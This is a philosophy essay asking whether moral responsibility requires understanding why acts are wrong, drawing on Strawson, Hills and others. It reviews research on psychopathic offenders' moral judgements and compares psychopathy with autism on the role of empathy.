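# Moral understanding as a condition of moral responsibility: psychopaths, moral deference and artificial agents

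## What responsibility requires and what it is to understand a moral reason

Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. It requires more than a correct verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible. A child can know that lying is wrong and have little idea why. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame or praise people who lack this understanding. Courts face the question with offenders who can say that what they did was wrong but seem to attach no importance to that. The question has recently come up again with language models, which give moral advice that many people rate highly.

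Being morally responsible for an act means being related to it in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate. This is different from causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. He caused the explosion, but he may not be to blame if he had no reason to expect it. Moral responsibility is also different from having a duty, which is what people mean when they say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one.

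### Control, knowledge and the will behind an act

Suppose that a nurse on a night shift reads a patient's diary while the patient sleeps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists would consider at least two conditions before blaming her. The first is whether she had the right sort of control over her action, which she would lack if someone had forced her. The second is whether she knew what she was doing and knew the moral reasons that bore on it. If she mistook the diary for the ward's logbook, she did not know what she was doing. The case is harder if she knew it was a diary but could not see what is wrong with reading one, because the answer then depends on what knowing the moral reasons requires. Almost any adult meets the condition if it requires only knowing that the act is wrong, but some people may not if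 it requires understanding why.

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave one reason to care about the answer in his 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". He argued that the emotions with which people respond to one another, such as resentment and gratitude, are largely responses to the quality of a person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses. Someone who hurts you by accident may cause the same injury as someone who hurts you out of contempt, but only the contempt warrants that kind of resentment. On Strawson's view, resentment involves a demand for due regard.

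A person can therefore escape blame in two different ways, which Gary Watson later named excuses and exemptions. The nurse who mistook the diary for a logbook has an excuse. The patient can still demand regard from her, and she did not withhold it. A small child who leafs through the diary is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand that regard from a small child. Strawson also exempted people "wholly lacking … in moral sense", and thought that others take an objective attitude towards them, which means managing, treating or training them rather than resenting them. He gave no test for how much moral sense a person has to lack.

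Later writers disagree about which thoughts resentment contains. If it contains only the thought that a person showed ill will, it can fit someone who was unable to do better. Strabbing holds that it also contains the thought that the person could have acted with a better quality of will, which would mean that it cannot fit such a person. Rosen reaches a similar result by appealing to fairness. He thinks resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. He also thinks it would be unfair to sanction someone who lacked the capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons against the act.

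Watson distinguished two senses of "responsible", attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it shows something about the agent's character or values. An agent is accountable when others may fairly respond to him with demands, resentment or sanctions. Watson argued that accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes people to adverse treatment. One such question is whether it is fair to hold someone accountable to standards when a squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to develop any respect for them. Attributionists hold that attributability is enough for accountability.

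David Shoemaker added a third sense, answerability, which concerns an agent's evaluative judgements. On his view, the nurse's act might be attributable to her because it shows that she is nosy. She might be answerable for judging that a quick look would do no harm, and accountable for how little regard she had for the patient. Philosophers use these labels differently. Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use "answerability" for something close to the attributionist view, and Derk Pereboom uses it for a kind of responsibility that sceptics about desert can accept.

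### Responding to reasons

The best-known account of the control condition is *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It starts from a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of not performing it. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that control depends on whether the process that actually led to the act was responsive to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks this control because they would have done the same thing whatever reasons there were.

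Fischer and Ravizza require the process that produces an action to be moderately responsive to reasons. Requiring it to respond to every sufficient reason would excuse anyone who does wrong in the face of a good reason, since they have failed to respond to that reason. If responding to some reason or other were enough, a nurse who would put the diary down only if it had a green cover would meet the standard. Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Receptivity has to show "an understandable pattern". If the nurse sees the risk of a reprimand as a sufficient reason to leave the diary alone, she should see the risk of dismissal as one too. The pattern must also include some moral reasons, so an agent who could recognise only penalties and rewards would not qualify. They ask much less of reactivity.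 It is enough that, in some possible situation, the same process would have led the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

Much then depends on what counts as receptivity to a moral reason. Someone may recognise that other people object to lying, and plan around their objections as he would around the weather. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides the capacity into three parts. In her example, Aleks can take two routes home, and the shorter one will injure a bystander. He has to identify the injury as morally relevant, count it against taking the shorter route, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler thinks an agent could do all of this without understanding morality. It might recognise, weigh and act on moral reasons by following a moral rulebook, with no idea why the rulebook is right.

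### Six abilities

The usual account of what the follower of the rulebook lacks comes from the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills. Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, defined moral understanding by a set of abilities, which Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, later restated. Let *p* be a true moral verdict and *q* the reason why it is true. A person understands why *p* if she judges that *p*, judges that *q* is why *p*, and in the right circumstances can do the following:

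1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that probably *p*;
4. conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that probably *p′*, where *p′* and *q′* are similar to *p* and *q* but not identical;
5. given *p*, supply the right explanation, *q*;
6. given *p′*, supply the right explanation, *q′*.

In the diary case, *p* might be "the nurse may not read the diary" and *q* "the patient wrote it for herself and has not agreed to anyone's reading it". A neighbouring verdict, *p′*, would be that the nurse may not read the messages on the patient's phone. The abilities that involve *p′* and *q′* are the demanding ones, because a person can rehearse an explanation of the diary case and still have no idea what to say about the phone. These abilities are also why Hills distinguishes understanding why an act is wrong from knowing why it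 is wrong. On her view, one can know why *p* and be unable to extend the explanation to a similar case. She compares understanding to know-how, which people mostly acquire by practice and rarely just from being told, and this comparison has made her account central to a dispute about taking moral advice on trust.

### Four people and a diary

Four people say that a nurse may not read a patient's diary. Anna has memorised a list of things nurses may not do, and this is on it. Bruno can also explain why: a diary is private, and the patient should decide who reads it. Clara can give the same explanation and apply it when the facts change.

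Suppose the patient has bandages over both eyes and asks the nurse to read yesterday's entry aloud. Anna's rule still forbids it, and Bruno can only repeat that diaries are private. Clara sees that the objection no longer applies, because the patient has now decided who may look inside. Suppose instead that there is an unlocked phone on the bedside table. Anna has no rule about phones, but Clara gives the same verdict as she did about the diary, for the same reason.

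David can do everything that Clara can, and he also treats the patient's interest in keeping her thoughts private as a reason in itself to leave the diary shut. Clara does not, because she knows which considerations count in morality but doesn't care about them. She leaves the diary shut because she wants to keep her job.

Anna and Bruno have what one may call shallow moral understanding: they give the correct verdict, and Bruno can recite a reason for it, but neither grasps why the reason counts. Opinions divide about Clara. On Hills's account, her understanding is complete because she has all six abilities. David differs from her in his motive, which Hills treats as a matter of moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right act. Like Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change out of self-interest, Clara does the right thing but earns no such credit.

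Others would say that Clara has missed something about the diary itself. On this view, grasping a consideration as a reason is at least partly a matter of giving it some weight in deciding what to do, and someone who gives the patient's interest no weight has learned only what other people treat as a reason. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, questions the common assumption that to understand morally is always to understand why some verdict is true, and proposes that the object of moral understanding can also be the support that a consideration gives to an action. The dispute about Clara is then whether she sees that the patient's interest supports leaving the diary shut or only that people think it does, though her answers to test questions would be the same either way.

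David too might fall short on a still more demanding reading, because he could give the patient's interest its proper weight without feeling any discomfort at the thought of her exposure. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, whom Semler quotes, want moral agents to understand the fabric of moral life "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense". Semler objects that most human beings may not understand morality in that way, since they often rely on intuition and find their own moral judgements conflicting and confusing. This is a good objection to the full standard, but a weaker one to the modest claim that grasping a moral reason involves some feeling for other people.

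Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also challenges Hills's account, but from the opposite side. She argues that the six abilities are too narrow because they all concern moral reasoning. Suppose a woman's brother once read her diary. She can tell at once what would be a betrayal in the cases of the diary, the phone and the bandaged patient, but when pressed for a reason she says only "because it's hers". Sliwa would credit her with understanding. She argues that people can come to understand why sexual harassment is wrong by going through it, even when they cannot put what they understand into words. On Sliwa's view, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and someone understands why an act is wrong when she knows enough about why it is wrong. Bruno has less of this knowledge than Clara. As part of her evidence, Sliwa points out that "I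 understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Riaz also takes moral understanding to be a kind of knowledge, and denies that there is anything especially deep about it.

Sliwa's complaint about articulacy seems right where responsibility is at issue. Plenty of people whom nobody would excuse could not explain, in their own words, why cruelty is wrong. But her view does not settle the disagreement over what "deep" means. Writers who use the word may mean that a person can explain a verdict and extend it to new cases, as Clara can, that he gives the reason weight, as David does, or that he feels something on the patient's behalf.

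### Having the capacity and using it

Sliwa also draws a distinction that both Hills's critics and her defenders can accept. Saying that someone has moral understanding can mean that she has a capacity or that she has understood some particular thing. Colour vision, for example, is a capacity, and seeing that this apple is red is something one achieves by using it. A person with misleading evidence about how courts administer the death penalty may fail to understand why it is wrong (supposing it is) but still have the capacity, since she would understand with better evidence. A newborn has only the disposition to develop the capacity.

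A related notion in the literature on responsibility is moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, whether or not a person uses it on a given occasion. Failing to use it is not generally an excuse. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe a man called Randy who promises to pick up some bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing and drives past the shop without the promise crossing his mind. He still seems to owe an apology. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that the processes that direct a person's attention are responsive to reasons. Clara, idly turning the pages of the diary at the end of a sixteen-hour shift, is in much the same position, because she could think about why it is wrong but isn't doing so.

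Someone who cannot understand a moral reason, as opposed to someone who merely does not, is a candidate for exemption, but this inability is much harder to establish. Anna's correct answer about the diary does not show that she can understand why it is correct. Nor would one wrong answer about the phone show that she is unable to understand, since she may never have had occasion to think about it. Evidence of incapacity would have to be repeated failures in cases where she knew the facts and was trying.

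Two questions arise about anyone who gives the right verdict but seems not to understand it, whether an offender with psychopathy (a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse) or a computer program. The first is what they are missing, and whether it is the capacity to understand or only its use. The second is whether this excuses them. Answering the first does not settle the second, because one can hold that Clara lacks deep moral understanding and still blame her without hesitation when she opens the diary.

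## Prisoners with psychopathy tested on right and wrong

Psychologists have spent about thirty years testing whether offenders with psychopathy understand that their acts are wrong. In most of the tests, the offenders make moral judgments, and their answers differ from other people's less than their reputation suggests. A few tests of quick, unintended reactions to words show clearer differences, but it is disputed whether such reactions have much to do with moral understanding.

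### The diagnosis

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed for use in prisons. It has 20 items, among them superficial charm, pathological lying, lack of remorse, shallow emotions, impulsivity and early behavioural problems. After a long interview and a study of the person's records, the clinician scores each item 0 if the trait is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if fully present, for a maximum of 40. The usual cut-off in North America is 30, while European researchers often use about 25. These cut-offs are conventions, since people have psychopathic traits to different degrees. According to Sinnott-Armstrong in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, fewer than one person in a hundred meets the threshold, but those who do commit a very large share of violent crime.

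People diagnosed with psychopathy are a more mixed group than the psychopath of philosophical examples, a lucid man who knows every moral rule and cares about none of them. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, likens psychopaths to the amoralist, a stock figure of older moral philosophy who knows the moral rules but does not subscribe to them. Yet full marks on fifteen items give the 30 points needed for the diagnosis, so a prisoner could in principle qualify with normal remorse and normal empathy. Few can have scores that uneven, but two prisoners with the same total may have rather different problems. They are not always lucid either. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital. Nine also had a diagnosis of substance abuse, and the seven with available IQ scores averaged 82. Sinnott-Armstrong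 calls psychopaths "famously articulate", but he told a reader who questioned this that he had never seen evidence for it.

Researchers also apply the word to different populations. Some test prisoners who score 30 or more, others use a lower cut-off, and many give a questionnaire to students or members of the public. A student who is more callous than most of his class may have little in common with a man serving a sentence for murder, so results for one may not hold for the other.

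### Hitting someone and talking in class

The test that has most influenced philosophers is the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. The experimenter describes a series of small misdeeds. Some of them hurt somebody, such as hitting another child or pulling her hair. Others only break a convention, such as talking in class. About each one the experimenter asks:

1. Was it all right to do that?
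2. How bad was it?
3. Why was it wrong?
4. Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

Most people say that hitting is worse than talking in class, that it is wrong because it hurts, and that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Talking in class is wrong because a rule forbids it, and becomes acceptable once the teacher permits it. According to Levy, children as young as three reliably draw this distinction.

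In the example of the nurse and the diary, Anna can answer the first question because it requires only a verdict. The third requires a reason, and Bruno can recite one. The fourth comes closer to testing what Clara can do, because it changes a fact and requires the person to judge whether the verdict still holds. Anna has only her list, so she would have to say that reading diaries becomes acceptable as soon as the hospital takes it off the list.

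In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small sample of people in psychiatric hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that they were legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. They did not distinguish the two kinds of misdeed in the usual way, and they were less likely than others to mention harm to the victim when explaining why something was wrong. Blair's explanation was that people who feel no empathy do not see another person's suffering as a reason in its own right, so they see hurting someone as against the rules in the same way as parking on a double yellow line.

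However, the psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever allowed it. This is odd, because if they saw all rules as mere conventions, they should have said that hitting is fine when an authority allows it. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an earlier release. Levy mentions another possibility, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones. If Blair is right, the answers about authority are weak evidence of what his participants believed. Their reasons may be more informative, because somebody who wanted to look reformed had a strong incentive to mention the victim. But this is a single finding from a small group.

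A later test of 115 adolescent male offenders only partly replicated Blair's result. When the usual rules applied, those with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional misdeeds as well as the others did. When the experimenters changed the rules, the high scorers drew the distinction less sharply than those with moderate scores. They also tended to find both kinds of misdeed more permissible than low scorers did, whereas Blair's participants had condemned both.

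Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to remove the incentive to look reformed. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of misdeeds, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. The prisoners therefore could not condemn everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. They found the same in a second study in 2014.

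Levy thinks that the new version measures something else. Blair asked people whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong without the rule. On Levy's account, Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked what normal people would think, and an anthropologist can answer that about a culture whose morality she does not share. Telling the prisoners how many items belonged in each half also made the task easier. Levy notes that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the prisoners were working out a pattern in other people's language. Levy also notes that, although the total checklist score made no difference, prisoners who scored higher on the checklist's emotional items sorted the list less well.

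Like Levy's anthropologist, a prisoner could pass this test without believing any of the verdicts he gives. The result still weakens the main evidence that psychopathic prisoners cannot tell moral rules from conventions, but it remains uncertain whether they see the distinction as more than a fact about other people. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of this question in which some participants said whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy merely fail to see what society condemns, psychopathy should be related to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggested that high scorers differ both in how they understand society's standards and in their own standards. However, the participants were American online workers, and prisoners might answer differently.

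It is also unclear how well the moral/conventional task measures moral understanding. Its designers seem to have expected the answers about seriousness, reasons and authority to go together, but Levy gives examples in which they do not, so people can have good reasons for unusual answers. Pinching someone hurts them, yet it is less serious than blocking a motorway ramp at rush hour. Boxers can waive the usual rule against punching them. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong because God forbids it makes morality depend on an authority, but it would be absurd to conclude that he has no moral understanding.

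### Dilemmas, accidents and threats

Cima and colleagues instead gave 21 moral dilemmas to their 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. Seven dilemmas involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. The other fourteen involved hands-on harm, such as pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train. Participants said whether they would do each act. All three groups said yes more often when the harm was at a distance, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The psychopathic offenders did seem less emotional, since a standard stress test raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in theirs. Cima and colleagues concluded that emotion is not necessary for judging dilemmas normally, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

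Fourteen men are too few to establish this. In four of the dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic offenders endorsed it 20 to 40% more often than the comparison groups, but with so small a sample, a gap like that could be due to chance. A 2012 study of 48 prisoners by Koenigs and colleagues did find a difference, mainly in the dilemmas where the harm happens at a distance.

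Asking people what they would do is also different from asking them what would be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment in which 102 students answered both questions. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to say that doing so was acceptable. This is better evidence than the Dutch data that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, because Cima and colleagues asked what people would do, where one would expect a difference, and found none.

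Dilemmas resemble the cases in which Clara and Anna differ, because no familiar rule settles them. But they measure Clara's ability poorly, since participants don't have to give reasons and philosophers disagree about the right answers. Someone who would push the heavy man may be callous or a conscientious utilitarian.

A study of accidental harm has a similar problem. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked prisoners to judge harms that nobody had intended, and those with psychopathy judged them more permissible than other prisoners did. One explanation is that a victim's suffering makes most people judge an accident more harshly, even when they know no harm was meant, and that it affects psychopaths' judgments less. But judging accidents leniently is not obviously a failure of understanding, since the nurse who mistakes the diary for the ward's logbook has a good excuse and it is correct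 to say so.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* points out that it is hard to tell why someone objects to pushing the man in a trolley case. He may be thinking of the victim's distress, or he may simply know that killing is forbidden. Judgments about threats are more revealing, because a threat can frighten someone without injuring them. Members of the public who scored high on psychopathy judged threats that would only cause fear much as they judged neutral acts, but they judged physical harm as other people did. Someone like this might see what is wrong with tearing up the patient's diary but not what is wrong with reading it. That would be a real gap in what Clara knows, but the participants were not prisoners. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* reports that when women in prison rated how serious the wrongs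 in a set of pictures were, their ratings did not correlate significantly with their checklist scores.

### How large the difference is

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, and others used tests in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who ranked moral reasoning from avoiding punishment at the bottom to universal principles at the top. The analysis did not include the moral/conventional task. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

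The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for Kohlberg's kind of reasoning. The paper's abstract describes both as significant, but the second has a *p*-value of 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so the true relation may be even weaker. However, the difference between these averages narrowly missed significance.

In some of the Kohlberg tests, people rank reasons, so these tests mainly measure what Bruno can do. In five samples given the most common of these tests, people with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to universal principles (a correlation of −0.22). In two samples, they gave slightly more weight to personal interest (0.11).

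Marshall and colleagues separately analysed a different sort of questionnaire, in which people report which concerns matter to their moral judgements. It is therefore relevant to the difference between David, who gives weight to the patient's interest, and Clara, who does not. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.26 with concern about harm and −0.17 with concern about fairness. Its correlation with concern about loyalty to one's group was −0.07, which was not significant. This is some evidence that people with psychopathic traits give less weight to harm to others, but it is hardly evidence that they give it none. It also depends on people reporting truthfully what they care about.

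The main analysis is limited in what it can show about psychopathic prisoners, partly because few of its participants were prisoners. Seven of the samples came from forensic settings, and together they contributed fewer than 400 of the 4,376 participants. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the type of sample affected the result, but with so few forensic participants they might have missed an effect.

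Total scores can also conceal effects that cancel out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) gave dilemmas to 60 offenders and found that different parts of the checklist predicted opposite choices. A study can therefore find no effect of the total score, as Aharoni and colleagues did, even when the emotional traits make a difference.

### Reactions to words

People can learn to produce correct verdicts and even good reasons, so some psychologists have looked for signs of understanding in reactions that are too fast to control. The idea is that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". In 1988 Hare and his colleagues gave people sets of three words, such as "foolish", "shallow" and "deep", and asked which two were closest in meaning. Most people chose "foolish" and "shallow", because both are unflattering, while people with psychopathy tended to choose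 "shallow" and "deep", because they are opposites.

Blair, Richell and colleagues (2006), in *They know the words, but not the music*, tested men in high-security English prisons. A word appeared on a screen, and a second word was added a fifth of a second later. The prisoner had to say as quickly as possible whether the second word was positive or negative. This is usually easier when both words are pleasant or both are unpleasant, as when "bomb" comes before another unpleasant word. This effect, called affective priming, was weaker in 24 prisoners who scored 30 or more on the checklist than in 20 who scored 20 or less. A parallel task with animals and fruit found no such difference between two groups of 18. The psychopathic prisoners therefore seem to connect words by meaning as other people do, but to be less affected by a word's emotional meaning.

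The experiment bears only indirectly on moral understanding, however, because nobody asked the prisoners a moral question. It used words like "song" and "bomb" to measure something close to the feeling that David might lack.

The Moral Categorization Task is more direct. In *Implicit moral evaluations*, Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016) again showed people two words in quick succession, for example "murder" and then "baking". Participants had to ignore the first word and say whether the second named something morally wrong. They had to answer within a fraction of a second, and the test uses the mistakes they made as a result.

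Cameron and colleagues explain each answer by three tendencies. With probability *I*, the person judges the second word correctly. If that fails, then with probability *U* the first word determines the answer. If that fails too, the person guesses "wrong" with probability *B*. When "baking" follows "murder", the probability of mistakenly calling it wrong is therefore

(1 − *I*)*U* + (1 − *I*)(1 − *U*)*B*.

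Suppose *I* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.5. Someone with a strong automatic reaction to "murder", say a *U* of 0.5, will make this mistake in 30% of trials. Someone whose *U* is 0.1 will make it in 22%. The person with the weaker moral reaction does better at the task, which makes the test hard to fake. A prisoner who wanted to seem more moral than he is would have to make extra mistakes of only this kind, each in less than a second.

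Across four experiments, people with stronger psychopathic tendencies had a lower *U* for words that named wrongs, but not for unpleasant words unrelated to morality. The first experiment tested 65 undergraduates.

Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on that paper, says that he and his collaborators have since given tasks of this kind to prisoners. He reports that words for moral wrongs automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners low in psychopathy, but that the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, who responded normally to unpleasant words without a moral meaning. He gives no sample sizes or figures and cites no published study of prisoners, so these results deserve less weight than the published ones.

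The results Sinnott-Armstrong reports are also hard to reconcile with the earlier priming experiment. Blair and colleagues found a weaker reaction to words whose emotional meaning had nothing to do with morality, while Sinnott-Armstrong reports normal reactions when the emotional content is not moral. The difference in tasks may explain this conflict. If it does not, one of the two results is misleading about whether prisoners with psychopathy lack a specifically moral reaction or have weaker emotional reactions in general.

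Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and he connects this with the idea of appreciation in insanity law. He relies on an analogy with implicit bias, in which people who sincerely reject racism still show biased automatic reactions in tests. The analogy can also be used against him, because hardly anyone would say that these people do not understand why racism is wrong. A missing automatic reaction therefore need not show that somebody fails to understand why murder is wrong. A detective who has worked on homicides for twenty years may barely react to the word "murder", while Anna might flinch at "diary" after years of drilling and still be unable to say what is wrong with reading one. An automatic reaction seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for what Clara can do. It is better evidence of whether a person's verdicts are sincere,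 and so of whether psychopaths are only repeating what other people say.

### Failing a test and lacking a capacity

Some philosophers object to inferring any general incapacity from these experiments. One reason is that, besides the trouble with the moral/conventional task, several studies failed to replicate the finding that psychopaths are worse at recognising emotions such as fear and sadness in other people's faces. Another is that many of the deficits depend on the situation. When experimenters direct psychopathic prisoners' attention to the relevant features of a face, the prisoners recognise fear normally, and their own fear responses can also look normal when they attend to the threat. The psychologist Joseph Newman attributes this to a fault in attention that makes psychopaths concentrate on their current goal and overlook whatever lies outside it.

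Brain scans do not overcome the objection. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned 88 imprisoned men while they watched people harm or help one another. In the implicit evaluation task, men higher in psychopathy showed less activity in two brain regions when they saw harm rather than help. But unusual brain activity does not by itself show an inability, and other studies have found it in psychopathic offenders who performed a task normally.

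If Newman is right, a psychopathic prisoner is like Clara at the end of her sixteen-hour shift in having a capacity that he is not using. But Clara is tired on one night, whereas the prisoner habitually overlooks things like another person's fear, and outside the laboratory nobody tells him where to look. His capacity is of limited use if it depends on someone else's prompting. The experiments do not show how often he can direct his own attention to another person's fear while pursuing another goal.

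They also leave Clara's other abilities largely untested. An experimenter could test them by explaining to a prisoner why an act is wrong, changing one of the facts, and seeing whether the prisoner changes his verdict for the right reason. The question about the teacher's permission does this for a single fact. Dilemmas vary more facts, but experimenters usually record only the prisoners' answers, not their reasons.

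## Autistic people and psychopaths compared: whether understanding needs empathy

Even if psychopaths lack deep moral understanding, the experiments do not show what that understanding consists of. An obvious suggestion is that it depends on empathy, since psychopaths are best known for lacking empathy. Philosophers have tested this suggestion by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Psychologists long described autistic people as lacking empathy too, but many autistic people are very conscientious.

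The comparison is part of an older dispute about what moral understanding rests on. Sentimentalists, who follow David Hume, think it rests on feelings for other people. Rationalists, who follow Immanuel Kant, think it rests on reason, in particular on asking whether one could want everyone in similar circumstances to act as one plans to.

### Learning from other people's distress

A toddler who hits another child usually finds the crying upsetting and stops. After enough such episodes, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself. Blair called the response behind this a violence inhibition mechanism, and suggested that psychopaths lack it. A child who does not mind the crying can still learn that adults forbid hitting, but he learns it the same way he learns not to talk in class.

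Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes two later versions of this argument. Shaun Nichols thinks that judging harm to be wrong requires both a stored set of rules against harming people and an emotional response to suffering, and that psychopaths have only the rules. He doubts that their reasoning is impaired, because very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can tell moral rules from conventions. Jesse Prinz makes the stronger claim that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement. On his view, psychopaths feel too little fear and sadness to develop guilt or distress at other people's suffering, so they cannot make moral judgements.

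The experiment on threats gives this account some support. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that people with psychopathic traits judged frightening threats leniently because knowing the meaning of an act does not produce a moral response without the right emotional process. Everyone hears from childhood that killing is forbidden, but fewer people learn an explicit rule against frightening others, so a person without the emotional response would have less to guide their judgment of threats.

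*Legal Responsibility*, a chapter on the punishment of psychopaths, argues that someone might need to have felt for another person at some time to learn what "wrong" means, but would not need to feel that way again whenever she used the word. The chapter is replying to the objection that people condemn massacres from centuries ago without feeling anything for the victims. It compares learning "wrong" to learning "blue". To understand "blue" fully, a person arguably has to have seen the colour at some point, but after that she knows what a friend means when he says on the phone that he has painted his room blue.

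In the diary example, this would allow Clara to understand why it is wrong for the nurse to read it even though Clara no longer cares about the patient, as long as she once cared about somebody. It would exclude a psychopath who has never cared about anyone. But the analogy holds only if there is just one way to learn what "wrong" means, and autistic people might have found another.

### The rationalist reply

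Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, argued that the case of autistic people supports a Kantian account of moral agency. In her view, psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy but only psychopaths are amoral, so a lack of empathy cannot explain why they are amoral. Bollard (2013) sets out this argument in detail in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*. Kennett thinks that autistic people have a "reverence for reason", a concern to do what reason requires, which psychopaths lack.

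Kennett's examples come from autistic people's accounts of their lives. Temple Grandin compares her memory to a library of videotapes of how people behave, which she replayed until she could predict what someone would do in a similar situation. Jim Sinclair describes meeting a person who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but did not know what, and had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett takes this to show that Sinclair saw the distress as a reason to act and reached the answer through a concern to do the right thing, without empathy.

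If Kennett is right about autistic people, moral agency does not require empathy, but she needs separate evidence that psychopaths lack reason. Wonderly describes a psychopath who realised on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station for beer money and seriously injured the attendant. Kennett argues that someone like this has no coherent conception of his ends and cannot step back from a desire to ask whether it gives him a reason to act. She adds that children begin to develop this sort of reflection and self-control at about the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions.

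In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) also argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. She points out that psychopaths overestimate their abilities, overlook information peripheral to their current goal and are slow to change a habit that no longer brings rewards. Such people would struggle to adopt the means to their own ends, or to see what would happen if everyone acted on their principles.

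But many imprudent people understand morality perfectly well. A gambler who has lost his house may easily see why theft is wrong. Wonderly notes that rationalists still have to explain why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much more severe than their general irrationality. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti also question whether the laboratory results show irrationality at all. A man who fails to notice information may not know how to achieve his end, but he could still be able to adopt the means once he knew them.

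### Reading, sharing and caring about feelings

Kennett's argument also requires that autistic people and psychopaths lack the same thing, and the evidence is against this. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is responding with a fitting emotion. Affective empathy includes both sharing another person's distress and being concerned about it. A nurse might see that a patient is embarrassed, feel embarrassed herself, and want to spare the patient further embarrassment. She could do any one of these without the others.

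Bollard describes an experiment in which parents, while playing with their children, pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough, they responded emotionally and tried to comfort the parent as often as the other children did. In another study, autistic people had trouble inferring what people in photographs were feeling, but once the experimenters told them, their emotional reactions were as strong as other people's.

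Psychopaths seem to have the opposite difficulty. In one study, 25 psychopaths did as well as 25 other people of similar age and intelligence at understanding stories that required them to infer the characters' thoughts. Yet psychopaths show weak bodily responses to other people's distress. Bollard concludes that autistic people have impaired cognitive empathy and largely intact affective empathy, while psychopaths have intact cognitive empathy and impaired affective empathy.

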